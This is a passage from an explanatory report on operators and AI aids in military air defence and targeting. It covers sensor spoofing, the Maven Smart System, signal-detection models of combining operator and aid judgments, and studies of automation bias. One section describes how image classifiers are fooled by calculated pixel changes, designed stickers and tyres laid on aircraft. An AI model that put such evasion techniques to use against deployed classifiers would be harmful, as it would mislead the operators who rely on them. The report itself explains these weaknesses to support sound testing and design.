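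Jamming interferes earlier in the process. The simplest kind masks radar echoes with radio noise, which lowers sensitivity, but operators can usually tell it is happening because the display fills with clutter and often shows the jammer's direction. Subtler jamming returns false echoes, so the software builds a track in the wrong place or at the wrong speed while the display looks normal. Jamming can also block both IFF replies and radio warnings, so silence on both may have a single cause, as it would with an electrical fault.

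### False positions at sea

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are very faint at the surface. A receiver may lock onto a stronger false signal and calculate a wrong position with no sign of a fault. Most large ships broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system meant to prevent collisions, so a ship that has calculated a wrong position passes the error on to everyone nearby. AIS also cannot verify who sent a message, so a crew can lie about where it is, and an outsider can fake broadcasts from a ship that is somewhere else.

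During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Gulf. One was the tanker Front Eagle, whose broadcasts placed it on land in Iran on 15 June. Two days later it collided with another tanker, the Adalynn, near the Strait of Hormuz. The Emirati authorities attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement, so the false positions may not have contributed to it.

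Crude false navigation signals are often easy to spot because every receiver that locks onto one calculates much the same position. The chart can then show a tanker on dry land, or dozens of ships at a single point. An error of a mile or two is more dangerous because nothing about it looks odd.

A sensor that does not rely on a ship's AIS broadcast can reveal that the broadcast position is false. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa and sailing almost to Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea, while live webcams showed both ships still tied up in Odesa. At sea, radar provides the same kind of check. If a ship broadcasts a position where the radar has no echo, either the broadcast or the radar is wrong.

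This check becomes less reliable when the warship's own position is false. Its radar still measures the distance and direction to an aircraft correctly, but the display draws the aircraft in the wrong place. An airliner in the middle of its corridor may appear well outside it. The misaligned launcher near Tehran produced a similar error by accident. If two ships have different position errors, the data link may also show one aircraft as two tracks.

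### What fools a machine and what fools a person

An image classifier, software that assigns a picture to a category, can fail on changes that a person would hardly notice. A simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a learned weight and adds up the results. Random noise barely changes the total because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel in the direction that raises the score for a wrong answer. With n pixels of roughly equal weight, and a change of the same size at each, the total moves about √n times as far as it typically would under random noise. For a million-pixel picture, that is about a thousand times as far. Modern classifiers are more complicated, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) argued that they are similar enough to this simple one to share its weakness.

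Changing the pixels requires access to the image on its way to the classifier. An opponent without that access has to change the object itself, and the change must still work at different distances, at different angles and in different lighting. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) showed that this is possible by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier misread the sign in every laboratory picture and in about 85% of the video frames they shot from a moving car. They had designed the stickers for that classifier, which an opponent may not be able to do.

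Some alterations don't require such knowledge. Russian crews have laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models had difficulty recognising an aircraft covered this way. A person would still recognise the bomber in the same image. The tyres may have had other purposes, such as limiting damage from small drones.

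People and classifiers differ partly because they rely on different features of an image. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly identified the object by its outline, while the standard classifiers they tested mostly used surface texture. People also have weaknesses, because they bring expectations to a picture and tire of looking. They lose much of their advantage when they only get a glimpse. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that images altered to fool classifiers also swayed people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second.

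Using a person and a classifier together therefore exposes some deceptions and does nothing about others.

| False input | Person looking at the image | Classifier | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated change to the pixels | Usually reads it correctly | May be confidently wrong | Comparing the two answers |
| Pattern stuck on a vehicle | Sees a vehicle with an odd pattern | May miss or mislabel it | Comparing the two answers |
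| Inflatable tank of the right shape | May be fooled | May be fooled | Heat or radar |
| Old image passed off as live | May be fooled | May be fooled | A record of when and where it was taken |

In the last two cases, agreement between a confident classifier and a confident operator is not independent confirmation, because both have accepted the same false input. Their agreement also adds no evidence when the display shows only the classifier's label, because the operator has not seen the sensor data.

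Even where a person and a classifier can disagree about an image, most of their disagreements will not be caused by deception. Suppose an opponent has altered one image in 1,000, and the person and the classifier disagree on 90% of altered images and 5% of unaltered ones. Fewer than 2% of their disagreements would involve an altered image. A disagreement is a good reason to check the image again, but on its own it is poor evidence of deception.

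### Whether a warning raises sensitivity or only suspicion

Commanders can warn operators that some of their data may be false. Operators may then examine the evidence better, which would raise their sensitivity, or they may simply challenge more of it, which would only shift their criterion.

Suppose someone catches 40% of manipulated records and wrongly challenges 5% of genuine ones, which gives a d' (a measure of how well they tell the two apart) of about 1.4. After a warning, they catch 60%. If they still challenge only 5% of genuine records, d' has risen to about 1.9 and the warning has made them better at detecting manipulation. If they now challenge 13%, d' is still about 1.4 and they have only become more suspicious. A trainer who counted only the catches could not tell these two cases apart.

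Biros, George and Zmud (2002) measured detection and false alarms in a field experiment with US Air Force personnel, who worked with a computer system that held some manipulated data. Traditional training changed neither. A warning about data quality improved detection. A warning combined with training just before the task also improved detection, but false alarms increased.

The warning alone seems to have raised sensitivity, since false alarms reportedly rose only when the researchers added training. The effect of the warning and training together is harder to interpret, because a rise in both hits and false alarms may reflect little more than suspicion. Catching more of the manipulated data went with more accurate work and more time on each problem, while more false alarms went with less accurate work. The extra time may be acceptable in a supply office, but less so in air defence.

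An experiment closer to air defence had less encouraging results. Thirty-two graduate students at the US Air Force Institute of Technology played air-defence commanders in two 20-minute simulations. They had to identify aircraft, decide whether to shoot them down and report any discrepancies between sources. The experimenters told them that an attacker might tamper with the network. About half the tracks had a discrepancy, such as a radar report that differed from the network's version of it. On average the students reported about 16% of the discrepancies in the first simulation and 19% in the second.

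Between the two runs, some students learned to compare the content of reports, some to notice when a track had too few or too many messages, and some to do both. None of these groups then did significantly better than the students who had no training. The group that learned to compare content found 7.6% of the discrepancies afterwards, against 23.2% for the untrained group. The content group had also found 7.6% before the training, so the training probably neither helped these students nor harmed them by overloading them with instructions.

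The students may have noticed more than they reported. The button for reporting a discrepancy gave no response, and some people assumed it was broken and stopped pressing it. As a shortcut, some also watched the score instead of comparing the sources, because the game deducted points for every second a hostile aircraft stayed in the airspace. With only seven to nine people in each group, a modest benefit from training could have gone unnoticed.

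People may also keep trusting a system that is under attack. In two experiments, Fields (2001, *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*) manipulated the information that a computer system provided. The attacks did not affect how much people relied on the system. Their reliance was related instead to how much they trusted computers in that kind of situation.

Research on face-to-face lies has found that training people to detect deception generally makes them readier to call statements false, including true ones. This is a reason to measure false alarms in any such training. In one experiment, just telling trainees about this bias reduced or removed it. Such a warning is easy to give, but it may not work as well for operators judging tracks, who have very different evidence from people judging speakers.

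### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts usually have more time than operators, and some use a formal method called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to test whether they have settled on the wrong explanation. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, devised it. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports each one, then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items and lists what to look for next.

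This method should help against deception, because a deceiver supplies plenty of evidence for the false story but may forget to remove the evidence against it. British and American intelligence handbooks recommend the method, but researchers have seldom tested it.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, asked 50 British analysts to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and the size of each tribe. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had been trained for half a day in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it. Of these, 36% chose the most probable tribe, compared with 33% of the others. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

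ACH also seems to have made the analysts less likely to use base rates, which in this problem were the sizes of the tribes. Only 12% of the ACH group used them, compared with 52% of the others. ACH gives no instructions for base rates, and they mattered a great deal here because the largest tribe was nine times the size of the smallest. Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as ACH requires, so the experiment is a better test of ACH as analysts use it than of ACH as Heuer designed it.

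The study did not test deception either. The instructions said that the captive had taken a truth serum and that his information was accurate. Dhami and colleagues saw no reason why a method that failed on a tidy problem should work on a messy one with misleading evidence. That is reasonable, but one of their results suggests that it might. Sixty per cent of the ACH group checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with only 4% of the others. Asking what follows if a key report is false is the part of the method most relevant to deception, and this problem contained no false reports.

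A more important weakness may be that the table treats each item separately, which discourages analysts from asking whether several items come from the same source. One forged AIS broadcast could reach an analyst through a ship's report, a commercial tracking service and an allied summary, and so fill three rows of the table. Whitesmith (2019) also found that ACH did not reduce the tendency to favour an early explanation. Analysts who suspect deception would probably do better to trace each item to its source before counting it.

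### Deception and severe stress together

Very little published research tests operators who face deception and severe stress at the same time. The experiments on threat described earlier mostly used evidence that had not been manipulated, and the experiments on manipulated data did not frighten participants. The US Navy came closer with Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), the research programme that Congress funded after the Vincennes shooting. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans to study decision support and training together in teams, and in 2004 the same three researchers published work on detecting deceptive air threats. However, even a demanding simulator does not put the crew's lives at risk.

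The separate findings suggest that stress and deception together would be worse than either alone. A frightened operator uses fewer cues, so a deceiver has fewer to fake, and one conspicuous fake may be enough. An operator in a hurry answers before a second sensor can contradict the first. Tired people neglect checks that bring no immediate result, as the artillery teams did when they stopped updating their map, and those checks are often the ones that would expose a false report. These are inferences from experiments that had other purposes, and nobody knows how large the combined effect would be.

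## When an AI aid improves the reading

Fear and lack of sleep don't affect software, so an AI aid could make up for some of the weaknesses that leave operators open to error and deception. But the aid makes mistakes too. Whether the operator and aid together read a track more accurately than the better of the two would alone depends on how often both make the same mistake and what the operator does when their readings differ.

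### Four jobs an aid can do

An aid can gather information, interpret it, recommend an action or carry the action out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework with stages like these for deciding which parts of a job to automate and how far. Software can do more or less at each stage. For example, it may recommend several options, or pick one and carry it out unless someone vetoes it in time.

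| Job | Example | Human limit it could relieve |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Flag a new contact or bring up the relevant image | Lapses, missed signals on long watches, cues that a stressed operator overlooks |
| Interpret | Calculate whether a track is climbing | Overloaded working memory |
| Recommend | Propose a radio warning or a check with another sensor | Failure to consider all the options |
| Act | Launch an interceptor at an incoming missile | Reactions too slow for the time available |

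Software that carries out the action on its own goes beyond decision support.

The jobs don't match the limits as closely as the table suggests. Software that calculated climb could have helped the operators aboard the Vincennes, but not a captain who asked about the wrong track number. Recommendations could reduce premature closure by giving a hurried operator several options to compare, or cause it by offering a single plausible first answer to settle on. Parasuraman and colleagues warned more generally that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination.

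### What Maven Smart System does

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. The system combines feeds from satellites, drones, radars and other sources, and the version at US Central Command drew on 179 of them in 2024. Computer-vision software searches the images and draws a yellow box around each possible target. A person checks the labels and selects a target. The software then proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The system also uses language models to answer questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

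Much of the benefit seems to come from gathering data faster. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that people used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Those figures are probably rhetorical, but if Cukor's were right, software that halved the time spent collecting would leave about 17 times as much time for analysis, even if it recognised no targets.

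The best-known evidence for Maven is a comparison of staff numbers. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as the 2003 Iraq war's cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise.

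This is evidence that far fewer people can now keep targets moving through the process, but much weaker evidence that they identify targets better. The comparison gives headcounts but no error rates, so readers can't tell how many of the chosen targets were the right ones. The exercises used simulations and practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Sensors and communications also improved over the 20 years between them, and nobody reported what 20 people could do with the new equipment but without Maven's AI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of machine learning from that of better links between computers.

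The claim has also grown in later accounts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for both the staffing comparison and a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but the hundredfold difference in her comparison is in staff, with equal performance.

Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did this, each decision could take at most 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be enough to confirm an obvious tank, but it leaves little time to find a second source.

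The software's accuracy changes with conditions. Soldiers in the corps noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and Probasco reports that they worked with its developers to improve it. One of CSET's main cautions is that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A d' measured in clear weather may therefore be higher than the software's d' in fog.

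### The best that two observers can do

Suppose the operator has a sensitivity (d') of 1.5 and the aid has a sensitivity of 2.0. On an even mix of hostile and harmless tracks, with no bias towards either answer, the operator alone would be right 77% of the time and the aid alone 84%.

The pair does best if each gives a number for how hostile the track looks, and the operator adds the two numbers after weighting them. If their errors are independent, each number's weight should be proportional to that observer's sensitivity. The combined sensitivity is then

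d'(both) = √(d₁² + d₂²) = √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5

which corresponds to about 89% correct. The pair gains because independent errors partly cancel when the operator adds the numbers.

Errors that the two observers share do not cancel. If r is the correlation between their errors, the best possible result is

d'(both) = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)]

When r is 0.5, this gives about 2.08, or 85% correct, which is hardly better than the aid alone. The best weights also change, and the aid's number should now count two and a half times as much as the operator's.

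| Correlation of errors | Combined d', best weights | Combined d', equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.87 |

The weaker observer stops helping when the correlation reaches the ratio of the two sensitivities. Here that ratio is 1.5 divided by 2.0, so the operator adds nothing at a correlation of 0.75.

Equal weighting loses little sensitivity in the top row because the two observers are fairly well matched, but it loses more when one is much worse. If an operator with a d' of 0.5 gave their own impression the same weight as the aid's, the pair's d' would be 1.77, below the 2.0 that the aid achieves alone.

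An operator and a classifier that work from the same blurred images will tend to misread the same ones. A buyer may therefore gain more from an aid that uses a different sensor than from a more accurate aid that uses the same one. In this example, raising the aid's d' from 2.0 to 2.4 while its errors stay correlated with the operator's at 0.5 would give a combined d' of 2.42. Keeping the aid's d' at 2.0 and making its errors independent of the operator's would give 2.5.

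### A second look at 1,000 tracks

The same reasoning applies to the month in which 1,000 tracks pass the warship and 10 are hostile. Suppose an aid judges the tracks first, catching 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It raises about 59 alarms. An equally accurate operator, whose errors are independent of the aid's, then looks at the same tracks.

| How the pair decides | Hostile tracks caught, of 10 | Harmless tracks flagged, of 990 | Share of alarms that are real |
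|---|---|---|---|
| Operator copies the aid | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Operator checks half the alarms and copies the rest | 9.3 | 26.0 | 26% |
| Both must say "hostile" | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Either may say "hostile" | 9.98 | 96.5 | 9% |
| Operator combines the strength of both readings ideally | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |

Requiring the operator and the aid to agree raises the share of alarms that are real from 16% to about 78%, but it lowers the hit rate from 95% to 90%. It also saves work, because the operator needs to examine only the 59 flagged tracks. If the operator just copies the aid, the share stays at 16%, no matter how many sign-offs the procedure requires. Checking only half the alarms has a limited effect, because the unchecked half still contains about 25 false ones.

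Whether agreement is a good rule depends on what the alarm leads to. If misses and false alarms count equally, requiring agreement cuts total errors from 50 to about 3.5. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, it gains nothing, because the extra missed attackers cancel the benefit of fewer false alarms. A crew might sensibly require agreement before firing but let either observer trigger a closer look.

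The ideal combination in the last row does better than the aid alone under both weightings. At 99 to 1, it reduces the weighted total of errors by 80%. But it requires that the aid show the strength of its evidence as a number and that the operator weigh that number properly.

Many aids give only a yes or a no. The operator's best strategy is then to require less evidence to call a track hostile after a yes, and more after a no. When both kinds of error are equally serious, *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* sets this threshold, beta, at the probability that the track is harmless divided by the probability that it is hostile, given the aid's answer. On the warship, an alarm lowers beta from 99 to about 5, and no alarm raises it to 1,881. The operator's own reading still counts in both cases.

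### How far people fall short

People do shift in the right direction, though usually too little. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments in which 113 people judged whether pictures of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The dots split 52% to 48%, so the task was hard. Participants did some trials alone and some with an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. After every trial, they learned whether they had been right.

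In the first experiment, the aid raised hits from 82% to 90% and reduced false alarms from 14% to 10%. Across the three experiments, d' rose by about 0.5, but ideally combining the participants' judgments with the aid's would have raised it by about another 1.0. The aid alone would have scored 93% hits and 7% false alarms, so participants would have done better by copying it every time. They would also have done better with the crude rule of answering "orange" only when their own judgment and the aid's were both "orange".

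The participants' thresholds help explain the shortfall. After the aid answered "orange", participants in the first experiment needed less evidence to say "orange" themselves, but the shift was only about half as large as it should have been. People who also saw a rating of the strength of the aid's evidence, such as 2.14, gained no more than people who saw the answer alone, which is discouraging for designs that rely on operators to combine confidence scores in their heads. Awarding and deducting points in the third experiment made little difference either.

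Bartlett and McCarley cite a similar result from a task closer to the battlefield. In Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), people using an automated aid to tell friend from foe moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also replicated the shortfall with a more realistic task than counting dots.

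An aid has to be fairly accurate to help. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but the 60% aid did not.

None of this laboratory work put participants in danger, and the two answers were equally common in the dot experiments, whereas hostile tracks are rare. A frightened or exhausted operator might gain more from an aid because their own reading is worse, but they might also be worse at combining it with the aid's. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

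### Better than the operator, worse than the better of the two

The shortfall also appears in many tasks besides those with dots and baggage. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

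The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

In one experiment, an AI was 73% accurate both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

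Another possible explanation for the hotel review results is that people gave their own opinions too much weight. The two-observer formula gives about 73% for ideal weighting if half the reviews were fake and the errors were independent, because people scoring 55% have almost nothing to add. Equal weighting would have given 70%, close to the 69% that people achieved.

Those experiments mostly predate current AI systems, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern when they pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on far less evidence. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers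 checked only small samples.

More capable AI has therefore not removed the problem so far, and could make it worse. As software overtakes people at more tasks, more crews will be in the same position as the hotel-review judges. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested are probably older than those now in use.

Dividing the work between the person and the AI may help. In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 review, each made the whole decision and the person had the last word. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, and the average gain in those experiments could have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better results. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways.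 On a ship, software might measure a track's climb while a crew member finds out whether an airliner is running late.

A military buyer should test the crew alone, the aid alone and the two together. A vendor who tests only an aided crew against an unaided one will usually find an improvement, but won't find out whether the aided crew is less accurate than the aid alone. Even if the aid does better alone, that doesn't settle whether to remove the operator. An aid can beat operators on thousands of ordinary tracks and still misread every decoy of a new type. An operator who overrules the aid too often lowers the average score but may be the only protection against those decoys, and an average over many similar trials is a poor measure of that protection. Law or policy may also require a person to decide, in which case the useful comparison is between the aided crew and the crew alone.

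### The cost when the automation fails

Crews also have to cope when an aid stops working. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that software did more at one stage or took over a later one. While the automation worked, performance improved as its degree increased (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). When it broke down and people had to take over, those who had used more automation tended to do worse (−0.34). They also tended to have lower situation awareness (−0.29).

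The harm was most likely when software moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This suggests that an aid that gathers and interprets information carries less risk than one that recommends an action. In air defence, however, the distinction is less clear, because a crew's action tends to follow from its identification, as Kaempf and colleagues found. A "hostile" label counts as analysis, but a crew with weapons ready may treat it much like a recommendation to fire.

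Jamieson and Skraaning question how far such findings apply to complex workplaces. They consider the selection of the 18 experiments reasonable, but argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways researchers can't predict from general rules. If so, designers would need to test the boundary between analysis and action in each new system rather than rely on it as a safe limit.

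The experiments on failure also tested complete breakdowns, which people can notice. A wrong label on a working display comes with no warning, and an operator who accepts the label shows automation bias without having to take over from the aid.

Whether an unreliable aid is worth having depends on when it fails. Suppose a hypothetical crew catches 80% of attackers unaided and 95% with a working aid, but only 50% when the aid fails, because the crew has come to depend on it. On average, the crew catches more attackers with the aid only if it fails during fewer than a third of attacks. Few armed forces would buy software that failed that often on ordinary days. But an opponent who can jam or fool the aid will try to do so just before attacking, so it may fail much more often during attacks than its peacetime record suggests.

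## Relying on the aid too much or too little

An operator shows automation bias by following a wrong label from the aid, or by missing an attacker because the aid raised no alert. An operator who overrules a correct label shows algorithm aversion. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the aid as much as its accuracy in the current conditions warrants.

A tester has to measure both how often operators follow the aid's wrong labels and how often they overrule its correct ones. An operator with no skill at spotting the aid's mistakes can avoid the first error by ignoring the aid, or the second by accepting every label.

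### Why operators stop checking

Operators check an aid less as it proves reliable, which is sensible up to a point. If an aid mislabels one track in 200 and a proper check takes 30 seconds, an operator who checks every track spends 100 minutes to find one error. With twenty tracks on the display, the operator has to take that time from other tasks.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while automation watched the engine gauges. Volunteers whose automation was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of its failures, while those whose automation alternated between more and less reliable caught about four-fifths. When watching the gauges was the only job, people caught most failures in either case, so competing work probably did more harm than too much trust in the automation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review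 by Lyell and Coiera that also found more errors when an aid is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated flight, some with only the gauges and others with an added aid that announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

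Experienced professionals can also rely too much on an aid. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. Most of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared.

How the advice is presented may also matter. Wharton Executive Education (2026) points out that a human expert hedges and sometimes admits not knowing, which prompts the listener to weigh the advice. A label on a display usually looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak.

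### Why operators stop listening

On the warship with 1,000 tracks a month, about five in six of the aid's alarms were false. An operator will notice this within days and may start to treat alarms as a nuisance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that an aid's false alarms made people less ready to act when it raised an alarm and less ready to trust it when it was silent. Missed events mainly reduced trust in the aid's silence. Lowering the aid's threshold to catch every attacker may therefore lead the crew to respond to fewer attackers.

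People also judge a machine's visible mistakes harshly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some people watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing whether to bet on the model or on a person. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier and came to distrust an aid after seeing it err. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when the aid did not deserve it.

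People also rely too little on an aid because they are confident in their own first answer. They know their own reasons and usually know much less about the aid's. How strongly they hold on to their answer depends partly on how well they think they can do the task alone. A large experiment on aircraft identification measured this directly.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

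Participants then completed ten test rounds. They had 10 seconds to identify each aircraft in the easier rounds, where its features were partly hidden, and 7 seconds in the harder ones, where one feature was completely hidden. After they answered, a "team member" usually offered an identification, and they could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether its advice was right.

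Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to reject it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot come closer to relying on it the right amount.

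The switching rates don't establish this on their own. The most knowledgeable people switched less often than the least knowledgeable, so if a low rate meant aversion, they would be the most averse. The share of switches that corrected a mistake is better evidence for the theory. Among participants who had done badly in practice, it rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

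As expected, self-confidence affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Both groups changed their answers about 24% of the time when the advice came from a human analyst described as extensively tested and trained.

Because the experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, it was right only about half the time, no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers. Anyone with some skill at the task would have done best to ignore it, but the descriptions gave no hint of this. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to an unfamiliar aid's reputation, and provides little evidence of how they adjust once they have worked with it.

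### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could see enough in those rounds to check the advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
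|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public in both the second and third rows. The second row gives mistaken switches, 20 by the cadets and 143 by the public, as a share of all the rounds in the first row. The third row leaves out the rounds with correct advice, about half the total, because nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. Its figures are therefore roughly twice as high. They come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI.

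Even the third row understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it includes rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake and so had no reason to switch. If first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, cadets who had first answered correctly switched to the wrong answer about one time in ten after wrong advice, and members of the public about one time in three.

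The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. If half the advice was right, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and the paper counts 229 of these, or 89%, as algorithm aversion. But cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they must already have agreed with much of the correct advice. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, and its totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to count cadets as averse to AI even when they kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. This means the figures don't reliably support its findings that aversion was far more common than automation bias and that cadets were as averse as the public. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a narrower problem, that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the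 aid.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets looks real, but it is hard to say how much is due to training. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and instruction in AI helped, but accept that they can't prove it. They had no untrained cadets for comparison. The Army also selects its cadets, and fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey. In addition, the public took the test in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made millions of people familiar with AI's confident mistakes, though the researchers doubt that this changed much for the average person.

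The cadets were also better at the task, which is a more serious difficulty. The matched public got 52% of the practice aircraft right, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five aircraft are a crude measure of skill, so some of the difference in ability probably remains. In the model, background in AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice, although it should have if lessons about AI explained the result.

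One finding does fit the training explanation. Across AI and human advisers combined, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy in this experiment, so the cadets gained nothing by considering it, but doing so would be a good habit with real equipment.

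The test also left out much of what an operator faces. Only the time limits put the cadets under strain, and they spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey that earned them a few bonus points. The aid flagged every event, so the cadets had no chance to miss one that it had overlooked. They also gave their own answers before they saw the advice, whereas an operator often sees the system's label first. An operator with no earlier answer to defend may be easier to mislead.

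### Whether stress increases reliance

A frightened or tired operator should rely more on a sound aid. In the earlier example of two observers, the operator had a sensitivity of 1.5 and the aid 2.0. If their errors were independent, the aid's reading should count 1.3 times as much as the operator's. If stress halved the operator's sensitivity, the aid's reading should count 2.7 times as much. Relying more on the aid under stress is therefore a fault only if people also get worse at noticing when it is wrong.

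*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments on this at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, with a short justification either way. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny.

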